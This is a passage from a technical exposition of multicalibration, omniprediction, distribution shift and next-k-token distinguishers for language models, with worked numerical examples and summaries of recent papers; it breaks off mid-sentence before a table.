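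The best rule on the right may differ for each loss, but f stays the same. The ground truth satisfies this with δ = 0 for all losses and all classes, because it gives the best action for every input.

A rule trained for one loss often can't be adapted to another. In an example from the same paper, x consists of two numbers between 0.1 and 1, and the outcome has probability x₁/(x₁ + x₂). If misses and false alarms carry equal loss, the best rule acts when x₁ > x₂. If a miss carries three times the loss of a false alarm, the best rule acts when 3x₁ > x₂. The two boundaries are lines with different slopes, and changing the cutoff of a linear score shifts its line without changing the slope.

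### A decision with unequal costs

Suppose an unnecessary treatment has a loss of 1 and a missed case has a loss of m. For a patient with probability p of having the disease, treating has an expected loss of 1 − p and not treating has an expected loss of mp. Treating is best when p is at least 1/(1 + m).

Consider again the calibrated but not multicalibrated predictor that outputs 0.7 and 0.3 in each of the groups A and B. The true rates, which patching recovers, are 0.6 and 0.4 in A and 0.8 and 0.2 in B. The average costs per patient are:

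| Cost of a missed case | Treat if p is at least | Cost using 0.7 and 0.3 | Cost using the true rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.500 | 0.450 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.225 | 0.200 |

With m = 3, the hospital treats everyone, because even the lower prediction is above the threshold of 0.25. It should not treat the members of B with prediction 0.3, because their true rate is only 0.2. If the comparison class contains the rule "treat everyone except this group", the original predictor can't be an omnipredictor with an error below 0.05. When both kinds of mistake count equally, the predictor's errors do no harm, because the threshold is 0.5, which never falls between a prediction and the true rate.

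### Why multicalibration is enough for convex losses

Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues prove that a multicalibrated predictor is an omnipredictor for every loss that is convex in the action and *B-Lipschitz*, meaning that the loss changes by at most B times the change in the action. The auditors are the rules in C, applied separately at each predicted value.

Take all inputs with the same prediction v, and suppose the predictor is calibrated, so that their outcome rate is v. Multicalibration then says that c(x) is almost uncorrelated with the outcome among these inputs. More exactly, the absolute covariance of c(x) and y, averaged over the predicted values, is at most α. The proof compares the action k(v) with the rule c in three steps:

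1. Replace c(x) by its average over the inputs with outcome 1 wherever y = 1, and by its average over those with outcome 0 wherever y = 0. Convexity ensures that this doesn't raise the expected loss. Nobody could use such a rule, because it depends on the outcome, but its loss is a lower bound for the loss of c.
2. Replace both averages by the overall average of c(x) on these inputs. The three averages are close because c(x) and y are almost uncorrelated, so this raises the expected loss by at most 2αB, averaged over v.
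3. The action is now constant on these inputs. The best constant action is k(v), which is the one the user of the predictor takes.

The predictor is therefore an omnipredictor with error 2αB. In the treatment example with m = 3, B is 3, so α = 0.01 gives an error of 0.06. This is more than the 0.05 at stake in the table, so a useful guarantee would need a smaller α. Losses that grow very steeply have weaker guarantees. Exponential loss has no finite B, so the theorem restricts the actions to an interval, which adds to the error. For α = 0.0001, the best choice of interval gives an error of about 0.028, compared with 0.0004 for squared loss.

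The same predictor also does well against weighted sums of rules in C, with an error proportional to the total weight. But the guarantee can fail for non-convex losses and for rules that act when some function in C exceeds a threshold. Within these limits, the guarantee applies to some ordinary loss minimizers, because networks that nearly minimize log loss are multicalibrated for small auditors at all sizes except the unlucky ones.

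With a yes-or-no outcome, one probability describes the whole distribution of y given x, but a shop deciding how much to stock needs more than one number. *Omnipredictors for regression and the approximate rank of convex functions* (Gopalan, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a shop that sells each unit for $1 and buys it at a wholesale price that changes daily. When that price is $0.30, the shop should stock the amount that demand exceeds with probability 0.3, and a forecast of average demand doesn't determine that amount. For convex Lipschitz losses, about $\varepsilon^{-2/3}$ numbers per input are enough to choose actions with an error of ε, whereas Lipschitz losses in general require about 1/ε.

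### Losses that need only calibration and multiaccuracy

*Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* gives a different proof, which shows when a condition weaker than multicalibration is enough. If outcomes were drawn from the predictor's own probabilities, f would be the ground truth, and $k_\ell(f(x))$ would be at least as good as any rule. This remains approximately true for real outcomes if replacing the generated outcomes with real ones barely changes the expected loss of each rule c and of the action $k_\ell(f(x))$. The paper calls these two requirements together *loss outcome indistinguishability*.

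Since y is 0 or 1, any loss can be written as

$$\ell(y,t) = \ell(0,t) + y\,\partial\ell(t), \qquad \partial\ell(t) = \ell(1,t) - \ell(0,t).$$

For a rule c, the expected loss on real outcomes minus that on generated outcomes is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[\,\partial\ell(c(x))\,(y - f(x))\,].$$

This is the error that the auditor ∂ℓ(c(x)) detects. That auditor depends only on x, so multiaccuracy makes the error small. For the action $k_\ell(f(x))$, the auditor depends only on the prediction f(x), so calibration is enough to make the error small.

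In the treatment example with m = 3, ∂ℓ is −1 for treating and 3 for not treating. According to the original predictor's probabilities, the rule that leaves out part of B has a loss of 0.55, but its actual loss is 0.45. The predicted loss of treating everyone is correct, at 0.5. The user wrongly treats everyone because the predictor overestimates the loss of the other rule, which it wasn't audited for.

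How hard multiaccuracy is to achieve depends on the functions ∂ℓ(c(x)):

| Losses | Auditors that multiaccuracy needs |
|---|---|
| squared, logistic and others of the form g(t) − yt | the rules c themselves |
| any bounded loss, if every rule has only two actions | the rules c themselves |
| any Lipschitz loss, convex or not | tests of whether c(x) lies in a short interval |
| any bounded loss | every bounded function of c(x) |

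In the first row, ∂ℓ(t) is −t. Logistic loss, ln(1 + eᵗ) − yt, which is log loss as a function of the logit, has this form. So does squared loss, after dividing by 2 and dropping a term that no action affects. The logistic regression on a, z and a constant therefore does at least as well as every weighted sum of its features on both losses, even though its predictions of 0.7 and 0.3 are not multicalibrated.

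Loss outcome indistinguishability is stronger than omniprediction. For the loss (y − t)⁴, ∂ℓ(t) is 1 − 4t + 6t² − 4t³, and multicalibration for C doesn't guarantee indistinguishability to auditors that compute this cubic of c(x). Some multicalibrated predictors therefore give incorrect estimates of a rule's loss, although they are still omnipredictors because the loss is convex.

Calibration combined with multiaccuracy, called *calibrated multiaccuracy*, also takes less computation to achieve than multicalibration. The algorithm alternates between correcting the predictor with auditors that take only x as input and recalibrating it. Both steps reduce the squared distance to the ground truth, so the algorithm never returns to an earlier predictor. If each search for an auditor finds one with a correlation of at least σ, about 1/σ² searches are enough, compared with 1/(α²σ⁴) in the best known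 bound for multicalibration. For α = σ = 0.1, ignoring constants, that is 100 searches compared with a million.

The saving in data is smaller. *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* (Lu, Noarov and Roth, 2026) proves that calibrated multiaccuracy with error ε requires about $\varepsilon^{-5/2}$ examples when the number of auditors is a fixed power of 1/ε, compared with $\varepsilon^{-3}$ for multicalibration. For ε = 0.01, that is 100,000 examples instead of a million, ignoring constants and logarithms. The method rounds each prediction at random to one of two neighboring values while keeping its average the same, which has no effect on auditors that depend only on x. A predictor that always gives the same output for the same input needs more data, about $\varepsilon^{-8/3}$ examples. *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2025) shows that calibrated multiaccuracy is strictly harder to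 achieve than omniprediction for proper losses, so it can be more than the user needs.

### The swap version

An omnipredictor need not be multicalibrated, so a good result on every loss doesn't show that all conditional errors are small. *Swap Agnostic Learning, or Characterizing Omniprediction via Multicalibration* (Gopalan, Kim and Reingold, 2023) shows that a stronger requirement, *swap omniprediction*, does ensure they are small. In this definition, an opponent looks at each predicted value v and chooses a loss and a comparison rule for the inputs that receive v. The predictor must do almost as well as the whole collection of rules.

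The predictor with outputs 0.7 and 0.3 shows the difference. Let a be +1 in A and −1 in B. No single weighted sum of a, z and a constant has a squared loss below the predictor's 0.21. But the opponent can use one weighted sum, 0.7 − 0.1a, where the prediction is 0.7, and another, 0.3 + 0.1a, where it is 0.3. Together they give the true rates and a loss of 0.20.

Gopalan and colleagues prove that swap omniprediction is equivalent to *swap multicalibration*, where the worst auditor may also differ at each predicted value. Swap multicalibration implies swap omniprediction by the three-step proof, which already treats each predicted value separately. The converse follows from applying the patching lemma at each predicted value, because the opponent can use the patched prediction as a comparison rule. This direction needs only squared loss, provided the class contains the patched rules. The original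 algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues already produces swap-multicalibrated predictors.

### Estimating the model's own loss

A predicted probability also implies an estimate of the loss. If 0.7 is the true probability, the expected squared loss of predicting 0.7 is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. H(p) denotes this expected loss at p; for log loss, it is the entropy. Someone who wants to know where a model f is unreliable could train a second model, g, to estimate the loss from x and f(x). *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) shows that g can estimate the loss more accurately than H(f(x)) only if multicalibration fails.

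The proof uses a formula that holds for every proper loss, where H′ is the slope of H:

$$\ell(y,v) = H(v) + (y-v)\,H'(v).$$

The actual loss minus the model's estimate is therefore (y − f(x))·H′(f(x)). To improve on the estimate, g must tend to be above H(f(x)) when this quantity is positive and below it when it is negative, so the product (g − H(f(x)))·H′(f(x)) is an auditor. If g's mean squared error is lower than the estimate's by a, this auditor detects an error of at least a/2. Conversely, if an auditor of the form δ·H′(f(x)), with δ between −1 and 1, detects an error β, then adding βδ to H(f(x)) lowers the estimate's mean squared error by at least β². The theorem assumes a loss between 0 and 1, so applying it to log loss requires keeping predictions a minimum distance from 0 and 1.

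For the predictor with outputs 0.7 and 0.3, the implied squared loss is 0.21 for every input, but the actual average is 0.25 in A and 0.17 in B. A second model that predicts a loss of 0.25 in A and 0.17 in B lowers the mean squared error of the loss estimate by 0.04² = 0.0016. This model uses only the group, but multiplying its correction to the implied loss by H′(f(x)) gives an auditor with the same sign as the average of y − f(x) in all four combinations of group and prediction.

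The test can't detect errors in predictions where H′ is zero, because the loss there doesn't depend on the outcome. For both squared loss and log loss, H′ is zero at 0.5. A model that predicts 0.5 for everyone has a squared loss of 0.25 on every case, so no second model can improve on its estimate of its own loss, even if the true rates are 0.8 in one group and 0.2 in another. Gollakota and colleagues suggest using several proper losses for which H′ is zero at different predictions.

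Some neural networks have one output for the probability and another for the expected loss, both computed from the same internal features. If the loss output estimates the loss better than H(f(x)), an auditor with access to those features could improve the probability output. A hospital's loss estimator, by contrast, may do better than H(f(x)) because it uses patient records that the model never received, even if the model is multicalibrated for all the inputs it did receive.

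Gollakota and colleagues tested the relation on two tabular datasets, on credit default and bank marketing, with 13 and 15 predefined groups. They trained six kinds of base model and four kinds of loss estimator. The estimators gained more on models with a larger calibration error in their worst group. For logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, which were well calibrated overall, the gain was negligible even within groups. These results suggest that training a loss estimator could serve as a practical audit, but failing to find a better one proves little. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) shows that estimating the usual multicalibration error can be NP-hard, and so presumably infeasible in the worst case, even for classes in which finding the function with the lowest training loss takes linear time.

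### A new population

Suppose the mix of inputs changes but the true probability given x stays the same, a situation called *covariate shift*. Let w(x) be the *density ratio*, which says how many times more common x is in the new population than in the old one. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[\,y - f(x)\,] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[\,w(x)\,(y - f(x))\,].$$

If w never exceeds M, then w/M lies between 0 and 1 and can serve as an auditor. A predictor that is multiaccurate with tolerance γ for a class containing w/M has an average error of at most Mγ in the new population. If the class contains only an approximation c to w/M, the bound grows by the average of |w − Mc| over the old population.

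*HappyMap* (2023) attributes this idea, *universal adaptability*, to a 2022 paper by Kim and others. People usually estimate an average outcome in a new population by weighting the old cases by an estimate of w, which requires inputs from the new population. A multiaccurate predictor does nearly as well as the best weighting function in the class, even if the new population is unknown during training. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) reports that in earlier studies such predictors performed as well as standard reweighting, and often better.

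The auditors must combine w(x) with f(x), as in multicalibration, for the predictor to remain calibrated in the new population as well. Its expected calibration error there is then also at most Mγ.

The bound Mγ quickly becomes useless as M grows, but the patching argument gives a better one. Adding the best multiple of w to the predictor lowers the squared loss on the old population by at least the square of $\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[w(x)(y-f(x))]$ divided by $\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[w(x)^2]$. So if no such patch lowers the loss by more than Δ, then

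$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[\,y-f(x)\,]\,\bigr| \le \sqrt{\Delta\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[\,w(x)^2\,]}.$$

For example, suppose 1% of the old inputs are of a rare type for which the model predicts 0.7 and the true rate is 0.6, while all other predictions are correct. Repairing this error would lower the squared loss by 0.0001. With Δ = 0.0001 and γ = 0.01, the bounds are:

| Share of the rare type in the new population | Largest ratio M | Bound Mγ | Bound from Δ | Actual average error |
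|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.10 | 0.013 | 0.010 |
| 50% | 50 | 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 100% | 100 | 1.00 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

An average error of 0.001 becomes 0.05 when the rare type makes up half of the cases. The guarantee for decisions also weakens, because the bound in *Omnipredictors* on the excess loss within a group is inversely proportional to the group's share of the data. If the new population contains inputs that never occurred in the old one, the ratio is infinite and the theory gives no guarantee. This is a problem for unusual prompts to a language model.

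Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*, prove that a multicalibrated predictor can even have nearly the lowest possible squared loss in every new population from a given set. The result needs a much stronger assumption about the auditors. On any group that isn't too small, if the true probabilities predict clearly better than a constant, some function in the class must do so too. This assumption excludes patterns that no efficient computation can find. To guarantee an excess loss of at most 0.03 for a predictor with ten possible outputs, the theorem also requires a squared multicalibration error below about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷.

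### When the outcome probabilities change too

Covariate shift assumes that the same input has the same true probability in every population. Wu and colleagues also consider *concept shift*, where that probability changes. They let the auditors depend on the outcome y as well as the input x, and require the class of auditors to contain the density ratio of (x, y) for each possible new population. If the squared multicalibration error is at most α, no post-processing of the predictions lowers the squared loss in any of these populations by more than 2√α. The predictor therefore stays nearly calibrated in each of them, but another predictor that uses x differently may be much more accurate in a particular population.

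When auditors can depend on the outcome, even the ground truth of the old population may fail, so a failure no longer shows that the predictor is wrong about that population. In one of the paper's examples, x₁ is a cause of a real-valued outcome y and x₂ is a consequence of it, with independent noise in each relation. The most accurate predictor uses both variables, but it fails an auditor equal to y − x₂. A predictor that uses only x₁ passes this auditor but is less accurate. If the class of auditors contains both a constant and y, a predictor can pass exactly only if its predictions determine the outcome with certainty, so no predictor passes exactly when the outcomes are random.

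## From yes-or-no outcomes to generated text

The theory so far covers a single yes-or-no outcome, such as whether the next token is "mind". But people use language models to write whole passages. The model draws a token from its own probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats, so the outcome is a string. Small errors at each token can add up, and a passage can have a defect that isn't visible in any single token.

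### How errors add up

Let p be the distribution of real documents and q the distribution of documents that the model writes. In both, the probability of a document is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so the KL divergence between whole documents of n tokens is the sum of the divergences at each position:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(\cdot\mid x_{<i})\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid x_{<i})\bigr),$$

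where $x_{<i}$ is the text before position i. Minimizing next-token loss therefore also minimizes the divergence between whole documents. But the sum grows with length. If a model's loss is 0.01 nats per token above the entropy, the divergence is 0.01 for one token and 1 for a hundred tokens.

*Pinsker's inequality* limits the advantage of any test for telling two distributions apart to at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, where KL is the KL divergence between them. Cao and Vempala derive a version for tests that read k tokens after a stretch of real text. If the excess loss is Δ nats per token, the average advantage of such a test is at most $\sqrt{k\Delta/2}$, however long the document is. For Δ = 0.01, the limit is 0.07 for one token and 0.71 for a hundred tokens. At 200 tokens it reaches 1, which is the largest possible advantage, so the bound is no longer informative.

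The bound is useful only for a model close to the truth, and a restricted class may contain no such model. Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, study how sequence length affects the divergence in this case. Another approach is to ask, as with yes-or-no outcomes, whether a model far from the truth can still pass every test of limited size.

### Likelihood and distinguishers

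Generative adversarial networks (GANs) learn to produce realistic examples by competing with a distinguisher trained to tell their output from real data. They were very successful for images but much less so for text. *Why GANs are overkill for NLP* (Alvarez-Melis, Garg and Kalai, 2022) argues that for text this competition is an indirect way of maximizing likelihood, which is the same as minimizing log loss.

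Their main lemma is a version of the patching lemma for distributions over texts. Suppose a distinguisher f(x), with values between 0 and 1, is higher by a on the model's texts than on the training texts, on average. Then the reweighted model

$$q'(x) = \frac{q(x)\,e^{-a f(x)}}{Z}$$

has a training loss at least a²/2 lower per text. The exponential makes suspicious texts less likely, and the constant Z makes the probabilities sum to 1.

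Conversely, suppose another model has a lower loss, and the two models' probabilities for any text never differ by more than a factor of C. Then the logarithm of the ratio of those probabilities, suitably scaled, is a distinguisher whose advantage is at least the difference in loss divided by 2 ln C. If the difference is 1 nat per text and C = e⁵⁰, the advantage is at least 0.01.

The equivalence fails if reweighting a model in the class can produce one outside it. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues give the example of modeling the ages of everyone alive by a uniform distribution from 0 to m. Any m below the age of the oldest person, who was 119 when they wrote, gives that person's age a probability of zero and makes the log loss infinite. Minimizing log loss therefore gives m = 119, which puts a sixth of the population at age 100 or above. Anyone could distinguish a sample of these ages from real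 ones, and a smaller m would make this harder. Reweighting the distribution could correct the error, but the result would no longer be uniform, so it would fall outside the class.

The two goals coincide for *log-linear* models, whose log-probabilities are weighted sums of fixed features plus a constant. The slope of the KL divergence with respect to a feature's weight equals that feature's advantage as a distinguisher, so at the minimum no feature distinguishes the model from the data. The same zero-slope condition makes logistic regression multiaccurate.

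For other models, Z is hard to compute because it is a sum over all possible texts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of just ten tokens. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues avoid this sum by giving the distinguisher only the beginning of a real text and one more token, which is either the real next token or one that the model generated. The reweighting then applies to one token at a time, so Z is a sum over the vocabulary. If the distinguisher's advantage, averaged over positions, is b, the loss falls by at least b²/2 per token.

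Repeating the step gives an algorithm much like the one for multicalibration. If it starts from equal probabilities for 50,000 tokens, a loss of 10.8 nats per token, and the tolerance is 0.1, it stops after at most about 2,200 rounds. On the training texts, the final model passes every distinguisher the search can find. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues point out that each round builds a larger model with a lower loss, so a developer may prefer to train a larger model from the start.

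Some tests are easy to run on a finished passage but hard to run one token at a time. Cao and Vempala give the example of a prompt that contains a logical formula, followed by values for its variables that make the formula true. Checking a complete set of values is quick. But a token-by-token test would have to determine whether the remaining values can still be chosen to make the formula true, and in general this is as hard as solving the formula.

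### Next-k-token distinguishers

Cao and Vempala therefore let the test read several generated tokens. A *next-k-token distinguisher* d outputs 0 or 1 at each position i of a document. Its output $d_i(x)$ may depend on the text before position i and on the k tokens from position i onwards. Its *advantage* is

$$a(d) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\Bigl[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[\,d_i(x)\mid x_{<i}=y_{<i}\,]-d_i(y)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

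We can estimate the advantage by cutting a real document y at a random position and letting the model write the next k tokens. We then apply the test to those tokens and to the tokens that really came next. The advantage is the average difference between the two results. As with yes-or-no outcomes, a negative value also shows that the model's text differs from real text.

Many evaluations of language models have this form. A grammar checker with a window of four or more tokens could distinguish a trigram model from real text. A grader of short mathematical answers is a distinguisher that outputs 1 when the answer is wrong.

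A test with a longer window can detect errors that a shorter one misses. Suppose real documents are long sequences of independent pairs of symbols, where each symbol is a or b. At every position a and b are equally likely, and the two symbols in a pair match 80% of the time. A model gives each symbol a probability of 0.5 regardless of the context. Its symbol frequencies are right at every position, so a test that reads a single symbol without its context finds no error. A test that reads whole pairs can detect the error, because the symbols match in only half of the model's pairs.

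At odd positions, where the pairs begin, the distinguisher outputs 1 if the two symbols of the pair differ and 0 if they match. At even positions it always outputs 0. At odd positions it therefore outputs 1 half the time on the model's text and a fifth of the time on real text, a difference of 0.3. The difference at even positions is zero, so the advantage is 0.15.

In this example, a next-token test could also find the error by comparing each symbol with the one before it. For the logical formulas, the test takes little computation only with the longer window.

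### Reweighting blocks of k tokens

A distinguisher with advantage α again shows how to correct the model, by making the passages it flags less likely. Windows that start at neighboring positions overlap, so the model can't reweight all of them independently. Correcting only one window per document would avoid the overlap, but the improvement per token would shrink as documents get longer.

Cao and Vempala instead sort the windows into k groups by their starting position. For k = 2, one group starts at odd positions and the other at even positions. The windows within a group don't overlap. Since the average difference over all positions is α, at least one group has an average difference of α or more. In that group, the correction changes the probability of each block w of k tokens, given the text s before it, to

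$$q'(w\mid s) = \frac{q(w\mid s)\,e^{-\alpha d(s,w)}}{Z(s)}.$$

The fall in loss follows from two standard inequalities, ln Z ≤ Z − 1 and $e^{-u} \le 1 - u + u^2/2$ for u ≥ 0. Together they give

$$\ln Z(s) \le -\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_q[d] + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2.$$

The expected loss on a block falls by $-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_p[d] - \ln Z(s)$, which is therefore at least $\alpha(\mathbb{E}_q[d] - \mathbb{E}_p[d]) - \alpha^2/2$. Averaged over the group, the difference in parentheses is at least α, so the fall is at least α²/2 per block. A document of n tokens contains at least n/(2k) such blocks, even when n isn't a multiple of k. The next-token loss, averaged over the document, therefore falls by at least

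$$\frac{\alpha^2}{4k}.$$

In the example, the correction multiplies the probabilities of mismatched pairs by $e^{-0.15}$, about 0.86, and then rescales:

| Pair | Real text | Model | Model after one correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.269 |
| bb | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.269 |
| ab | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.231 |
| ba | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.231 |

The loss falls by 0.021 nats per token, well above the guaranteed 0.0028. A full correction would multiply the mismatched pairs by 0.25 and lower the loss by 0.096 nats per token.

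The corrected model still writes one token at a time. To find the probability of the next token, it adds up the new probabilities of all blocks that begin with the tokens written so far and continue with that token. In the example, the first symbol of a pair keeps its probability of 0.5, and the second now matches it with probability 0.537. If mismatches were more common after *a* than after *b*, the correction would also lower the probability that the first symbol is *a*. Removing a defect can thus change the probabilities of tokens that come before it.

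### Self-boosting

As in the theorem on unlucky sizes, this limits a loss minimizer's errors even if nobody finds the distinguisher, provided the corrected model belongs to a slightly larger class. Cao and Vempala call this *self-boosting*.

Cao and Vempala work with *recurrent neural networks*, which read a text one token at a time and keep a working memory of it. The corrected network must contain the original network and the distinguisher, and it must evaluate different continuations without losing its memory of the text so far. Keeping two full copies of the network would make this possible, but the size would double with every correction. They instead copy only the part that serves as working memory. Each correction then enlarges the memory by a fixed amount, so the total size grows only with the square of the number of corrections.

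The self-boosting lemma then considers a series of limits on a network's size, memory and running time. Each limit is generous enough for the corrected version of any network within the previous one. Let $L_j$ be the lowest next-token loss within limit j, and suppose that

$$L_j - L_{j+1} \le \frac{\varepsilon^2}{4k}.$$

Then no distinguisher of the stated size has an advantage above ε against the loss minimizer at limit j. If one did, the corrected network would fit within limit j + 1 and have a loss below $L_{j+1}$, which is impossible. By the counting argument used for unlucky sizes, at most $4k\ln|\Sigma|/\varepsilon^2$ limits fail the condition, where |Σ| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary.

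The main theorem applies this to all distinguishers that are recurrent networks with at most ℓ nodes and at most τ steps of running time. For a vocabulary of fixed size, minimizing next-token loss yields a network that none of them can distinguish from real text with an advantage above ε, and its size is

$$O\!\left(\frac{k^2(\ell+k)}{\varepsilon^4}\right).$$

The size does not depend on the length of the documents or on how complicated their distribution is. Cao and Vempala also prove a version that limits the number of bits each node may store, so the network can't pack a large computation into very long numbers.

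To find a suitable limit, Cao and Vempala use their procedure of comparing a model of random size with a slightly larger one. They draw the starting limit at random from a range ten times as long as the number of limits that can fail, so training two models is enough with probability at least 0.9. This probability applies only to the number of models trained, and the network that the procedure returns has the same guarantee however many it takes.

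The constants are large. For a vocabulary of two tokens, k = 10, ε = 0.1 and distinguishers with up to 1,000 nodes, the procedure starts with networks of 130 billion to 16 trillion nodes.

Suppose the training documents contain mathematical derivations that a small network can check. The theorem then implies that the model's derivations of up to k tokens are correct almost as often as those in the documents, on average over the places where a derivation might begin. If a tenth of the derivations in the documents are wrong, about a tenth of the model's will be too.

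This is a counterpart of multiaccuracy, not of multicalibration, because the distinguishers read the text but don't receive the model's probabilities. For a yes-or-no outcome, a patched network computes f(x) anyway and can pass it to the auditor. For a passage, the corresponding number is the model's probability that the next k tokens will have some property, and computing it means summing over all possible continuations. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that when the model gives its answers to a kind of question a probability of 70%, they are right 70% of the time. Whether trained models achieve this has to be measured.

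### Running time

The networks in the theorem are moderate in size, at least in terms of growth rates, but they may be extremely slow. To correct a block of k tokens, the construction goes through all $|\Sigma|^k$ possible blocks before it outputs the next token. Each further correction calls the previous network for each of those blocks, which multiplies the running time by roughly $k|\Sigma|^k$. For a vocabulary of two tokens, the final time limit is

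$$\tau\cdot\bigl(k\,2^k\bigr)^{O(k/\varepsilon^2)}.$$

In the example with k = 10, even the smallest starting limit allows more than 10¹³⁰⁰⁰ steps per token. The loss minimizer might not need that many, but the proof requires a search over all networks within the limit, which no real training run could do.

Longer windows also make the condition on the loss stricter. For a tolerance of ε = 0.1 and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens:

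| Window k | Largest permitted improvement at the next limit (nats per token) | Blocks to try before each token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0025 | 50,000 |
| 10 | 0.00025 | about 10⁴⁷ |
| 100 | 0.000025 | about 10⁴⁷⁰ |

Cao and Vempala think exponential running time is unavoidable for some distributions, such as texts in which a large number precedes its prime factors. For more regular texts, a shortcut might replace the full enumeration. In the example with pairs, the network only has to store whether it is in the middle of a pair and which symbol came first. Cao and Vempala suggest looking for such shortcuts with dynamic programming, which reuses the results of smaller calculations, or with random sampling. Neither would help with every kind of text, so the theorem gives little reason to expect a fast model to pass all tests of long passages.

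### Transformers and gradient descent

Most large language models are *transformers*, which do a roughly fixed amount of computation per layer for each earlier token they consult. The self-boosting lemma holds for any family of models in which the corrected model meets a slightly larger limit, so it would apply to transformers that satisfy this requirement. The requirement is plausible for windows of one token. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues note that a network whose last layer turns scores into probabilities can absorb a distinguisher as one more feature in that layer. For longer windows, the network would also have to consider possible continuations before it outputs a token, and an ordinary transformer cannot enumerate a large number of them. The recurrent networks in the proof can take many steps per token, and their nodes can multiply and divide as well as apply ReLU. A version for transformers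 would need a different construction or a narrower class of distinguishers.

The theorem also assumes exact minimization. If training ends e nats per token above the minimum for its limit, the same argument gives

$$a(d) \le \sqrt{\varepsilon^2 + 4ke}.$$

For ε = 0.1 and k = 10, an excess of only 0.01 nats raises the bound from 0.1 to 0.64. At k = 25 the bound exceeds 1, so it guarantees nothing. Cao and Vempala also leave open how many documents training needs. Li et al. (2025), in *On the Generalization Ability of Next-Token-Prediction Pretraining*, bound the error from limited data for transformers in terms of the number of training sequences, their maximum length and the number of parameters. This bound helps limit e, but it doesn't show that gradient descent finds the minimum or that a slightly larger transformer can contain the correction.

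A 2026 paper by Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, *How reinforcement learning after next-token prediction facilitates learning*, suggests that the gap between the loss minimizer and the trained model can matter. It studies training data that mix short answers with long ones that spell out the reasoning. One task is to find the parity of d bits, or whether the number of ones is odd or even. In the paper, reinforcement learning after next-token training improves on next-token training alone. If the answers in the data are correct, a model that matched their distribution would already give the right parity every time, so any improvement in accuracy means that next-token training hadn't produced such a model. For a simplified linear model, Tsilivis and colleagues prove that the two stages together learn parity efficiently, provided that the share of long answers isn't exponentially small in d.

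### Text that continues the model's own output

In the definition of advantage, the text before each window always comes from a real document, so the guarantee covers the first k tokens the model writes after real text. It doesn't directly cover the thousandth token of an answer, where the model may have written most of the context itself.

Suppose real documents never contain the symbol #, but a model outputs it with probability 0.001 at each position and writes only nonsense afterward. This mistake raises the log loss by only 0.001 nats per token. A test that looks for # in the ten tokens after a real text has an advantage of about 0.01, so the model passes at a tolerance of 0.1. Yet about 63% of the model's texts turn into nonsense within 1,000 tokens. What the model writes after a # affects neither the log loss nor the advantage, because no real document contains that context.

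Cao and Vempala present their theorem as an answer to the problem of accumulating errors, because the required network size doesn't depend on the document's length. This is true for windows of fixed length that follow real text. Covering an entire 1,000-token answer requires a 1,000-token window. As the window length k increases, the required network size grows as a power of k, but the time limit grows exponentially.

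## Rare contexts and contexts that are hard to identify

A model can have nearly the lowest possible log loss and still give badly wrong probabilities in some contexts. These contexts may be too rare to affect the average loss much, take too much computation to recognize, or never occur in the source of the training text.

### How large an error a rare group can hide

At a size that isn't unlucky, a network within ε of the lowest squared loss can gain at most α + ε from a patch that a small auditor supplies. Correcting an average error of δ on a group with share p of the data gains pδ², so

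$$\delta \le \sqrt{\frac{\alpha+\varepsilon}{p}}.$$

With α + ε = 0.0001, the average error on a group that makes up 0.1% of the data is at most 0.32. For a group that makes up 0.01%, the bound reaches 1, the largest possible error, so the bound allows any error on a group that makes up 0.0001%. Błasiok and colleagues therefore guarantee good calibration only for groups "of sufficient likelihood".

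For log loss, the same argument gives half the value under the square root. Pinsker's inequality gives another bound, on the distance from the truth. Let Δ be the model's excess log loss, the amount by which its expected loss exceeds the entropy. For a single yes-or-no outcome, the inequality says that $(f^*(x)-f(x))^2$ is at most half the KL divergence at x. Since no input has a negative divergence, the average divergence within the group is at most Δ/p. The average absolute error in the group is therefore at most

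$$\sqrt{\frac{\Delta}{2p}}.$$

This bound holds even if no one can identify the group, and errors inside the group can't cancel. But it requires the model to be close to the true distribution, and being close to the best network of its size isn't enough. If a model's loss is 0.01 nats per token above the entropy, the bound reaches 1 at p = 0.005, so it guarantees nothing for contexts that make up less than half a percent of the text.

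Log loss restricts confident mistakes more strongly than this. Suppose an event always happens in the group and the model gives it probability q. This adds −p ln q to the expected loss, so q must be at least $e^{-\Delta/p}$. For Δ = 0.0001, this minimum is 0.90 for a group that makes up one in a thousand cases, 0.37 for one in ten thousand, and only 0.000045 for one in a hundred thousand. In the last case, the model could treat a certain event as almost impossible.

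### How many examples a rare group supplies

A rare group might still supply plenty of examples if the training set is large. The observed frequency of an outcome in N cases has a standard error of at most 0.5/√N. An error of δ equals two standard errors when N is 1/δ², so detecting an error of 0.1 takes about 100 examples and detecting one of 0.01 takes about 10,000. In a corpus of ten trillion tokens, the figures are:

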